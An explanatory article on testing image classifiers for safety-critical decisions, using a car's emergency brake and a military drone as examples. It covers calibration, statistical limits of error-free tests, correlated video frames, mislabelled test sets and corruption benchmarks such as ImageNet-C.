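# Testing image classifiers for safety-critical decisions: robustness test tools and the STAR project

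## What must be shown before an image classifier makes safety-critical decisions

An image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a photograph or a medical scan, and labels what it shows with a name from a fixed list. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to tell a truck from a tank by training on examples rather than by following rules someone wrote down. Developers now build classifiers into cars that brake for pedestrians and weapons that search for vehicles, where a wrong label can injure or kill.

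Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can harm users, the public or the environment. No such system is free of risk. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report by a committee of US experts, defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and treats a system as safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates. Engineers have standards for showing that ordinary hardware and software are safe, such as IEC 61508, whose safety integrity levels are ranges of tolerated failure probability. Image classifiers do not fit these standards well, so researchers have devised other tests for them. These include counting errors on new photographs and STAR (Systematic Testing of AI Image Recognition), a tool for predicting which tests a classifier will fail.

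### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, sums the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, to reduce a measure of the errors on the training set, a collection of images that people have already labelled.

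Suppose that a drone photographs roads from above, and that its classifier has three classes: army truck, armoured carrier and tank. An officer uses the labels when choosing what to attack. For one photograph the logits are 4 for truck, 1 for carrier and 0 for tank. Most networks turn logits into scores with the softmax function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. Here the scores come to 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. They are positive, they add up to one, and the class with the highest score becomes the label: truck.

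A score of 0.936 means that "truck" came out well ahead of the other two classes, not that there is a 94 percent chance the vehicle is a truck. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −4, −7 and −8 produce exactly the same scores. The scores don't show whether any of the three classes fits, and even an image of a haystack would get three scores that add up to one. Such scores obey the axioms of probability, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes in discussing a network that scores images for the presence of a vehicle, but they are not guaranteed to match how often the event happens.

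A model is calibrated when its confidence scores match how often it is correct. For example, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) explain in *Beyond Overconfidence* that about 80 percent of predictions made with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Developers can adjust the scores after training. One common method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number $T$, which they fit on a separate batch of labelled images. With $T = 2$, the truck's score drops from 0.936 to 0.736 and the label stays the same. The adjustment is less reliable when later images differ from that batch, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) warns that unfamiliar images can still receive high scores after it.

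Averaging over classes can also hide poor calibration. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025) distinguishes confidence calibration, which concerns only the top score, from class-wise calibration, which concerns the scores for a particular class. A classifier might label 900 photographs "truck" and 100 "tank", each with a top score of 0.9. If 846 of the truck labels and 54 of the tank labels are right, then 900 of the 1,000 labels are right, as a score of 0.9 should mean. But an officer who acts on the tank labels will be wrong nearly half the time.

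A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while an object detector has to find each object and output a box with a position, a class and a score. A detector can therefore fail in more ways. It can miss a truck, draw a box around empty road, assign the wrong class to a good box, or put a box in the wrong place. Before testing a detector, engineers have to decide how much its box must overlap the one drawn by a human annotator for the detection to count.

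### How a high accuracy can hide missed pedestrians

The model under test is the classifier or detector being evaluated. Testers run it on a test set of labelled images that the developers kept out of training, because a network can do well on its training images by fitting their incidental details. A test case is one image, with any alterations the tester has made, together with the correct output. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right.

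In a hypothetical example, a model for a car's emergency brake only has to indicate whether an image contains a pedestrian. Its test set has 1,000 images, 50 of which contain one.

| | Output: pedestrian | Output: no pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 30 | 20 (missed detections) | 50 |
| No pedestrian present | 10 (false alarms) | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

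The accuracy is (30 + 940) / 1,000, or 97 percent. A program that output "no pedestrian" for every image would reach 95 percent. The false alarm rate is 10 in 950, about 1 percent, but the miss rate is 20 in 50, so the car would fail to brake in two out of five cases where a pedestrian is present.

Accuracy also depends on the share of images that contain a pedestrian. If half of the 1,000 images did, and both error rates stayed the same, accuracy would fall below 80 percent with the same model. Developers can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which the system counts a pedestrian as present. Suppose a lower threshold cuts the misses in the table from 20 to 2 and raises the false alarms from 10 to 60. Accuracy drops to 93.8 percent, but the brake is much safer, provided that needless braking does not cause crashes. The right threshold depends on how much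 harm each kind of error does, which the table does not show.

### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* contrasts a program that returns the day after a given date with one that takes a radiology image and returns whether the patient has cancer. The date program's specification fits in a few lines. Any wrong output is a bug, and nobody would accept a version that was right for 99 percent of dates. For the cancer program, no one can write rules that determine the right answer for every image, which is why developers turned to machine learning, and one wrong answer is no reason to reject the program. Testers want to know how often such a model errs and on what kinds of images.

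In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, assumes that engineers have complete written requirements and can check each stage of the design against them. But people recognise a child half hidden by a pushchair, or a man carrying a door, without being able to list the conditions that make either a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set does not fill this gap, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases and a training set covers only its own images, in which dangerous cases are often rare. The National Academies recommend specifying how much training data a model needs and along which dimensions the data must vary, such as the size, colour and speed of other vehicles. These requirements describe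 the training examples but do not define "pedestrian".

Testers also cannot try every possible image. The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, or 146,097 days, so a tester could run the date program on all of them. But a colour image of only 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. When ordinary software has a large input space, testers use the program's logic to divide the inputs into groups, such as the last days of February in leap years, and try a few from each. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes this practice and explains that there are too many possible states for it to be exhaustive. Classifiers are harder to test this way because nobody knows which images belong in the same group. A classifier that correctly labels one truck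 in light rain may mislabel the next truck in light rain.

A learned classifier is also harder to repair than hand-written software. When the date program fails on 29 February, a programmer finds the faulty line and corrects it. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, draws the same contrast for automatic braking. The designer of hand-written software decides in advance how the car responds to its sensors, and reviewers can check the code against those decisions, but nobody has made them explicitly for a learned model. When a learned model misses a pedestrian, the error results from many weights acting together. The National Academies consider it impossible to inspect a large network's internals for errors and gaps in coverage. The usual repair is retraining on more images, which can change weights throughout the network, so testers have to repeat the tests that the old version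 passed.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the methods in ISO 26262 remain usable when a program lacks a specification or can't be interpreted, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the testing methods and about half of the verification methods (which check designs and code against requirements) remain usable. With a specification but a program that no one can interpret, nearly all of the testing methods remain usable, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. Neural networks must therefore be assessed mostly by testing, without the specification that makes ordinary tests conclusive.

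### Four questions about one drone

Whether the drone's classifier is good enough depends on the answers to four questions, and it can do well on one but badly on another.

- How often does the model fail in the conditions its designers expected?
- Does it keep giving the right answer when the image changes?
- What does it output for things that its training images did not contain?
- Does the whole system stay safe when the model errs?

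A failure rate means little unless we know which conditions it applies to. The operating conditions are the range of scenes, sensors, weather, viewpoints and objects that the designers intend the system to handle. For the drone, they might be farmland and paved roads, daylight, dry weather or light rain, heights between 100 and 300 metres, and one type of camera. Images from the same source and conditions as the training images are called in-distribution. Test images usually are in-distribution, because developers tend to collect one set of photographs and set part of it aside at random. If all the photographs came from two flights in July, the test set gives a good estimate of the failure rate for those flights but a poor one for the rest of the operating conditions.

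Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct outputs when its input changes in ways that leave the right answer unchanged. Testers measure it by applying transformations, which are defined changes to an image such as rotation, blur, fog or an added object. A corruption is a transformation that imitates natural degradation from noise, blur, weather or compression. A truck in an aerial photograph is still a truck when the image is rotated 90 degrees, so the rotated copy can keep the original's label. Testers can therefore make thousands of new test cases from images they already have, but they have to check that each transformation preserves the right answer. If they add so much artificial fog that nothing is recognisable, they learn little about the model from an error on that image.

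The textbook's chapter *Safety* gives a formal version, in which $f$ is the model, $d$ a measure of distance between images and $\varepsilon$ a limit on that distance:

$$\forall x, x': \; d(x, x') < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x')$$

This formula requires any two images closer together than $\varepsilon$ to get the same label. No useful model can satisfy this everywhere. A photograph of a truck can be morphed into a photograph of a tank through a long series of steps, each smaller than $\varepsilon$. If no step may change the label, the last image is still labeled "truck". A model that labels both photographs correctly must therefore change its label between two nearly identical images, so testers can only measure robustness around particular images and against particular changes. The formula also requires only that the label stay the same, not that it be correct, so a model that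 labels every version of a truck "tank" satisfies it.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. The alteration may be a pattern painted on a truck's roof, or changes to pixel values too slight for a person to notice. Slight changes can be enough because an image has so many pixels that, as the National Academies explain, small changes to many of them add up to a large change overall. A model may pass every test on corruptions such as fog, which aren't designed to fool it, and still fail against someone who searches for the worst change available.

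In distribution shift, the images met in use differ from the training images, but the classes stay the same. Winter is one cause. A tester can add digital snow to a July photograph, but this reproduces only part of the effect of real snow, which also covers the road, shows up wheel tracks and changes where drivers park. Shift can also come from a change in how often each class appears. If carriers were rare in training and the drone now flies over a column of them, an error that hardly affected the average becomes typical.

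An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it falls outside what the training images covered, and the right output depends on why it does. A truck under snow is OOD because the conditions have changed, and the model should still output "truck". A combine harvester is OOD because its class is unknown, and since none of the three labels is right, the best output is a refusal. Tighter operating conditions do not remove the need for refusals, because new kinds of object can turn up even where the system is meant to operate. The National Academies call such settings "open worlds".

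The most dangerous unknown objects for the drone are confusers, which are objects outside the target classes that look enough like a target for a model to mistake them for one. A field ambulance on an army truck's chassis is an example. Confuser rejection means declining to label a confuser as any of the known targets. Softmax cannot do this alone because it always scores one of the three target classes highest. The designers have to add a minimum score or a separate check, and a stricter check that rejects more ambulances will usually reject more real trucks too.

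Good answers to every question about the classifier would still not show that the drone is safe to use. A model harms no one until a machine or a person acts on its output, so *Safety* treats safety as a property of the whole system and every learned model as an unreliable component whose mistakes the rest of the design must keep from causing harm. The drone could descend for a second look, compare its photograph with a heat image, or wait for the officer to confirm the label. The National Academies say that a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, which may allow its vision system to recognise the object. Measures like these can make a system acceptable even if its classifier is mediocre. A system with a good classifier can still be dangerous, because an officer who has seen 500 correct labels may confirm the next one without looking, or a correct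 label may arrive after the truck has driven off and an ambulance has taken its place. Tests of the classifier alone will not reveal either failure, however many images they use, and the National Academies want evidence on integrated systems as well as on their components.

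## Failure rates measured on held-out images

Suppose the drone's developers set aside 30,000 photographs at random before training, and the finished classifier labels every one correctly. Its failure rate on photographs like these is probably low but may not be zero, since a classifier that mislabels 1 image in 50,000 would pass the same test more often than not. The result does give an upper limit on the failure rate, but only under conditions that image tests often don't meet.

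### What a test without failures proves

Let $p$ be the probability that the model errs on an image drawn at random from its operating conditions. If the images are independent of one another, the chance that it labels $n$ of them correctly is $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely a clean result becomes, and testers usually rule out any $p$ for which that chance is below 5 percent. The limit is where

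$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Turned round, $n$ tests without a failure support a failure probability below about $3/n$, with 95 percent confidence. To support a claim of less than 1 in 10,000, the developers need about 30,000 images and no errors.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95 percent confidence" means an error-free test would have had at most a 5 percent chance of occurring if the failure rate were above the limit. It does not mean that the claim has a 95 percent probability of being true. Repeated attempts make an error-free result more likely. If ten teams each test a model that errs on slightly more than 1 image in 10,000, there is about a 40 percent chance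 that at least one of them gets an error-free result. The same problem arises when one team retrains after every failed test, draws new images and reports only the last attempt. Reusing the old images is worse, since the team can keep adjusting the model until it fits them.

A test with one error can still support the claim, but it needs more images. With one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $4.7/n$ instead of $3/n$, so the same claim needs 47,000 images instead of 30,000. To pass reliably, a model must have a much lower failure rate than the one claimed. A model that errs on 1 image in 100,000 still makes at least one mistake in about a quarter of 30,000-image tests.

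The limit applies only to the kind of image and the kind of error that the testers counted. If 5 percent of the 30,000 images in a test of a car's emergency brake contain a pedestrian, the classifier could detect the pedestrians in all 1,500 of those images and still have a miss rate as high as 0.2 percent. The National Academies want the task divided into scenarios in data sets for safety-critical uses, with the possible severity of harm stated for each. Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 in each of 20 scenarios would take 600,000 images.

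### Safety integrity levels and the errors of current classifiers

For a safety function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, IEC 61508 sets the tolerated failure probability per demand. The bands below come from *10B SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), and the last column applies the $3/n$ rule to the upper end of each band.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Tests without failure needed |
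|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 30,000 |

*Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) describes this kind of probabilistic testing as a direct estimate of the probability that software fails on demand. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 "highly recommends" probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but also notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

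In 2020 Lohn compared deep networks with these levels using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to compare classifiers. Top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which a model's highest-scoring label is correct, was in the upper 80s for the best models at the time. Their top-5 accuracy, the percentage for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring ones, was in the upper 90s. Both failure rates exceed 1 in 100 per use, and Lohn placed them at the lowest level, SIL 1, although a top-1 error above 10 percent is strictly too high even for that level.

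Failure limits for systems that work continuously are set per hour instead, and the gap is far larger. A camera system that classifies ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. To fail no more than once in 1,000 hours, the loosest limit Lohn lists for aviation, it would need an accuracy of 0.99999997. The loosest limit for cars is 1,000 times stricter. Demonstrating even the aviation accuracy would require classifying about 108 million independent images without an error.

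This comparison is rough. A model tested on ImageNet must distinguish 1,000 classes, some of them nearly identical, and Lohn grants that one error in a million may be an unfair goal for such a task. Safety integrity levels also apply to whole functions, and a braking system that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect her in the next. But the National Academies report that public data sets exist for very few safety-critical applications, so a better comparison is hard to make from published results.

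The gap remains in newer results. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use as its test set, and ran ten models on the 48,114 that show at least one of the 1,000 classes. EVA-02, an image classifier, was the most accurate, with 91.4 percent right. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that accepts images, got 77.6 percent right. The comparison most favourable to the models uses only the 28,685 images that show a single class and on which the old and new labels agree. EVA-02 still got 3.1 percent of these wrong, and that figure is probably too low, since leaving out disputed images tends to leave out difficult ones.

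An error rate of 3.1 percent is in the SIL 1 band and is about 300 times the upper limit for SIL 4. At ten images a second, it means about 1,100 errors an hour. A model with three vehicle classes has an easier task and may do much better, but its developers would have to show that on their own images. Lohn considered reliability on unfamiliar images even more important, and held-out tests of this kind do not measure it.

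### Why 30,000 video frames are not 30,000 tests

Filming is the cheapest way to collect 30,000 images. If the drone records 300 clips and the developers keep 100 frames from each, they have enough images for the SIL 4 row of the table. But consecutive frames show the same truck on the same road in the same light. A model that labels one frame correctly will probably label the next correctly too, so the second frame adds little evidence.

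Statisticians measure this with a correlation $r$ between the errors on two frames from the same clip. At $r = 0$ the errors are unrelated, and at $r = 1$ the model gets either every frame in a clip right or every frame wrong. If the error on a single frame has variance $\sigma^2$, the number of errors in a clip of $m$ frames has the variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)r]$$

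The first term is what independent frames would give, and the second comes from the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of frames that tend to fail together. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of frames by it gives the number of independent images that would carry the same information. For the 300 clips of 100 frames:

| Correlation $r$ | Design effect | Equivalent independent images | Limit on failure rate after a clean test |
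|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 15,075 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 2,752 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 594 | 0.51% |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 1% |

With a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same clip, a test that seemed to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 supports only a rate below about 1 in 200. Adding more frames from the same clips hardly helps. Taking 200 frames per clip would double the number of images but raise the equivalent number of independent images only from 594 to 597. Taking 50 frames from each of 600 clips would raise it to 1,176 and keep the original total number of images.

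Testers cannot estimate $r$ from a clean test, because there are no errors whose pattern they could study. They can estimate it from earlier tests that the model failed, or assume the worst and count clips instead of frames. The design effect is also only an approximation here, since it describes the spread of an estimated rate, not the chance of a clean result. Clips can depend on each other too, because those from one flight share the weather, the camera and perhaps the same trucks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops limits that remain conservative when testers cannot rule out correlation.

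### Wrong labels in the test set

When an image has the wrong label, recognising the object correctly counts as a failure, so even a perfect model would have a failure rate above zero on a test set that contains such images.

Such labels are common in the standard test sets. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12 percent of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong and that 3.8 percent of the images contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, set aside the images on which the annotators were unsure and got 11.1 percent from the same relabelling. An earlier relabelling by another group gives 15.7 percent, and the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 percent of images. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has far fewer wrong labels. Guo counted a label there as wrong when the most common choice among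 about 50 human votes was another class, which happened for 0.8 percent of the images. But in a test of 30,000 images, even 0.8 percent would produce about 240 failures caused by wrong labels. Even one such failure could prevent a developer from showing a rate below 1 in 10,000.

Having experts recheck every image where the model and the label disagree would find many of the bad labels, but it would miss cases where both make the same mistake. Guo ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels and found 1,892 validation images where all of them disagreed with the label. Among those with a clear annotation, 61 percent had a wrong label. A model trained on labels made in the same way as the test labels may well share their mistakes. Correcting ImageNet's labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and EVA-02's by only 0.05, probably in part because EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet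 and had learned some of its errors. For a safety claim, failures hidden by shared mistakes are worse than correct predictions counted as failures, because they make the model look better than it is.

Relabelling everything is slow. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators and repeatedly had to rewrite their guidelines as new problem cases turned up. Sometimes the image alone was not enough to determine the label. They corrected a "Saharan horned viper" to a sidewinder, a species that looks almost the same to a non-expert, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The drone's testers could avoid much of this work by photographing vehicles whose type they already know, but this would limit them to vehicles they can arrange to photograph.

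### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Thirty thousand independent, correctly labelled images are expensive but within reach. Some safety functions need far lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start from requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. They ask what an observer can conclude after running a program for $t_0$ hours without a failure. If the observer had no knowledge of the failure rate beforehand, the probability that the program survives another $t$ hours is

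$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a test of a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Similarly, after a classifier has labelled 30,000 images correctly, the chance that it will label the next 30,000 all correctly is about one half.

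The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the test inputs represent real use, and that the observer has no strong grounds for confidence before the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider several possible grounds and find each of them weak. One is the developer's record. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product $n$ times out of $n$, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. They think combining different kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

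In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) held to this conclusion but rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had read into it. The level of dependability engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and the weak point had moved to the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether an output is correct. For an image classifier, the oracle is the set of labels.

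Zhao and colleagues show how much prior evidence can save. In their method an assessor need only state a probability $\theta$ that the system already meets an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, a failure rate well below the rate $p$ that the test has to demonstrate. The method then assumes the worst case compatible with that statement: with probability $\theta$ the true rate is exactly $\varepsilon$, and otherwise it is just above $p$. Each clean test makes the first possibility more likely relative to the second. For 95 percent confidence the odds have to reach 19 to 1, which for small rates takes about

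$$n = \frac{\ln\left[19\,(1-\theta)/\theta\right]}{p - \varepsilon}$$

tests without failure. Their example is a driverless car that has to match the fatality rate of human drivers, about 1 in 92 million miles, and whose engineering goal is a rate 100 times lower. Without a prior, the demonstration takes 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that the car meets its goal needs only 69 million, but one who is 10 percent confident needs 476 million.

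The same formula applies to the drone. If engineers are already 90 percent confident that the classifier meets a goal of one error in a million images, they can show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with about 7,500 test images instead of 30,000. The best ImageNet models err on several images in a hundred, so such confidence in a classifier alone would be hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues expect the confidence to come from simple safety channels, built without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means and which can stop the car. The saving therefore depends on the design of the whole system. The method also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others, and that neither the car nor its surroundings change.

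Retraining violates the last of these assumptions. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles and an assessor is 80 percent confident that the new version is no worse. In the cautious calculation by Zhao and colleagues, the new version then needs about 170 million miles of its own, or 19 million if the assessor is 99 percent confident. A developer who retrains a classifier after every few errors may never finish testing any version of it.

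Redundancy could reduce the number of test images needed even more. If two classifiers err independently, and each errs on fewer than 1 image in 100, both will err on fewer than 1 image in 10,000. Testing each classifier on about 300 images without a failure would be enough to support this claim. Lohn points out that car makers already build functions at the highest automotive safety level from two components of a lower level, provided that the components are sufficiently independent.

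Independent failure is a strong condition for software. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Combining the versions was more reliable than using a single one, but much less reliable than if they had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two classifiers never err by day and each errs on a tenth of the photographs taken at dusk, which make up a tenth of the total. Each has an overall error rate of 1 in 100. Even if their errors at dusk are unrelated, they fail together on 1 image in 1,000, ten times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall error rates.

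Guo's 66 classifiers all missed some of the same images, including 204 that had a correct label and showed a single labelled object. Those 204 are 0.4 percent of the validation set. If classifiers with anything like these error rates made their errors independently, all 66 would never miss the same image. The 66 had all learned from ImageNet's labels, so a pair with different training data or different sensors, such as a camera and a heat imager, might share fewer failures. To find out how many, testers have to run the pair as a single system and count the images on which both are wrong. Showing that this happens on fewer than 1 in 10,000 images again takes about 30,000 independent images.

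## Tests with altered and generated images

If the drone's 30,000 test photographs all come from clear July days, testers can add fog to them and keep the labels instead of waiting for foggy weather. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and they use it when they cannot specify the right output for every input but know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare.

Whether a change to an image changes the correct answer depends on the task. *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models* (Liao, 2024) gives the example of a model that assesses the size of vegetables, which should change its output when the vegetable gets bigger. Similarly, if the classifier takes the drone's flying height into account, a truck enlarged to twice its length may no longer match any real truck.

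### Consistent answers and correct answers

Testers can score a model's labels on altered images for consistency or correctness. Consistency is the share of images that get the same label before and after the change. Correctness is the share that get the right label after the change. Suppose a tester blurs 1,000 aerial photographs, and the model had labelled 900 of them correctly before the blur.

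| | Right after blur | Wrong after blur, label unchanged | Wrong after blur, label changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before blur | 830 | 0 | 70 | 900 |
| Wrong before blur | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 60 | 90 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 90 to 85 percent. This drop understates the damage, because the blur made 70 right labels wrong but also happened to make 20 wrong labels right. Consistency is 89 percent, which is higher than the accuracy on the blurred photographs because it includes 60 photographs that the model gave the same wrong label both times.

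Measuring consistency requires no labels, so testers can use hours of unlabelled flight footage. If a change to an image preserves the right answer, a model that switches its answer is wrong at least once. But a model can be consistently wrong, so a claim about failure rates must be based on how often its answers are correct.

Either score can mislead when testers average it over many strengths of a transformation. Liao describes a model that does well on images rotated by less than 10 degrees and much worse at larger angles. Its average score over all angles is poor, but the model may be good enough for a camera on a level mount. In *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, Liao and Chen compared four classifiers with the same accuracy and the same average worst-case accuracy, and found that their outputs varied with the background in visibly different patterns. Testers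 should therefore report results for each strength separately.

### Corruption benchmarks

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced the best-known set of altered images, ImageNet-C, in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions to each of ImageNet's validation images: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, and changes to brightness, contrast, shape, resolution and file compression. Each corruption has five strengths, so every image has 75 altered versions.

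Some corruptions are much harder than others. To put them on one scale, the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. With $E_{s,c}$ as the model's error rate on corruption $c$ at strength $s$, the corruption error and its mean are

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \text{CE}_c$$

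Here is the calculation for two corruptions, with invented error rates:

| | Model's error at strengths 1 to 5 (%) | Sum | AlexNet's sum | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 20, 24, 28, 34, 44 | 150 | 400 | 37.5% |
| Motion blur | 25, 30, 40, 50, 55 | 200 | 400 | 50% |

The mean corruption error is about 44 percent, which means the model makes somewhat fewer than half as many errors as AlexNet. Its actual error rate is 35 percent on average and 55 percent under the strongest blur. The mean corruption error is useful for ranking models, but a safety engineer needs the error rates themselves.

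A model can also get a low mean corruption error just because it classifies clear images well, so a second version of the measure subtracts each network's error on clear images before dividing. If that error is 15 percent for the model and 40 percent for AlexNet, the fog ratio becomes (150 − 75) / (400 − 200), or 37.5 percent, and the blur ratio becomes 62.5 percent. Blur therefore reduces this model's accuracy by nearly two thirds as much as it reduces AlexNet's.

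Networks have improved since 2019, though unevenly. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) measured the accuracy of a range of networks on clean and corrupted images. Shot noise is the graininess of pictures taken in low light.

| Network | Clean | Shot noise | Motion blur | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.1% | 56.3% | 47.6% | 44.3% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 73.5% | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.5% | 72.3% | 67.3% | 65.4% |
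| DeiT | 84.6% | 75.4% | 70.9% | 69.0% |

ResNet50 is about four points less accurate than DINOv2 on clean images but 23 points less accurate in artificial snow, a gap that tests on clean images would not have revealed. ConvNeXt is the most accurate of the four on clean images, but DeiT beats it under all three corruptions. Even DeiT mislabels almost a third of the snowy images, which is far too many for any safety integrity level.

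These numbers depend on how strong the benchmark's designers made the snow. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) used only strength 3 for road scenes, because earlier work had found strength 1 too weak and strength 5 too strong. The drone's testers would do better to base the strengths on its operating conditions, such as fog with a visibility of 500 metres. They also cannot count 75 versions of one photograph, or 75 frames from one clip, as 75 independent tests.

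No list of corruptions is complete. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), which extended this kind of test from classifiers to detectors, states that nobody can foresee every condition a car will meet. A shared list still lets different laboratories compare results. The engineering association IEEE published a standard for such tests, IEEE 3129-2023, in June 2023. According to the AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry, *Standard for Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition*, testers must measure a set of indicators for robustness to interference and to adversarial attacks. The standard also sets robustness requirements and provides a framework for assessing them, which outside laboratories can use to score individual products.

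### How slight haze can hide a person from a detector

A useful measure for a person detector is how many false alarms its users must accept to avoid missing someone. In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) tested several leading person detectors of the time on common image degradations. They also simulated haze and defocus more realistically using stereo images, which are pairs of pictures taken from two nearby positions that let software work out how far away each point is.

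Distance matters because haze hides far objects more than near ones. The usual formula, the atmospheric scattering model, is

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $J$ is the brightness of a point in clear air, $d$ its distance from the camera, $\beta$ the density of the haze, $A$ the brightness of the haze itself and $I$ the brightness that the camera records. The contrast between a truck and the road shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$. With $\beta$ at 0.01 per metre, 37 percent of the contrast remains for a drone at 100 metres and only 5 percent for one at 300 metres. The fog in ImageNet-C is a pattern laid over the photograph without regard to distance, so it does not reproduce this effect. Pezzementi and colleagues found, however, that they could sometimes predict a detector's robustness to the distance-based versions without having the distances.

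The damage is measured by how much the false alarm rate must rise for the detector to still find the same pedestrian. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.9 in the clear image, and a threshold of 0.9 lets through one false alarm in 10,000 images. If haze cuts her score to 0.4, the detector finds her only if its users lower the threshold to 0.4. That might let through one false alarm in every image, 10,000 times the original rate.

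A blog post by Philip Koopman, one of the researchers, also called *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018), shows the images on which moderate blur and haze did the most damage to the MS-CNN detector. In all of them, the false alarm rate needed to keep detecting the person rose by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000. These worst cases don't show the average loss, and the detectors are now eight years old. But Pezzementi and colleagues saw performance collapse after changes that people can barely perceive, so testers can't judge by eye which changes are harmless. The changes were ordinary degradations, not adversarial attacks.

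### Combinations of transformations

In real use, conditions change together. Fog often comes with poor light, and a moving camera adds blur. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) point out in *TestifAI* that a lane detector may work in fog alone and with motion blur alone but fail when the two are combined.

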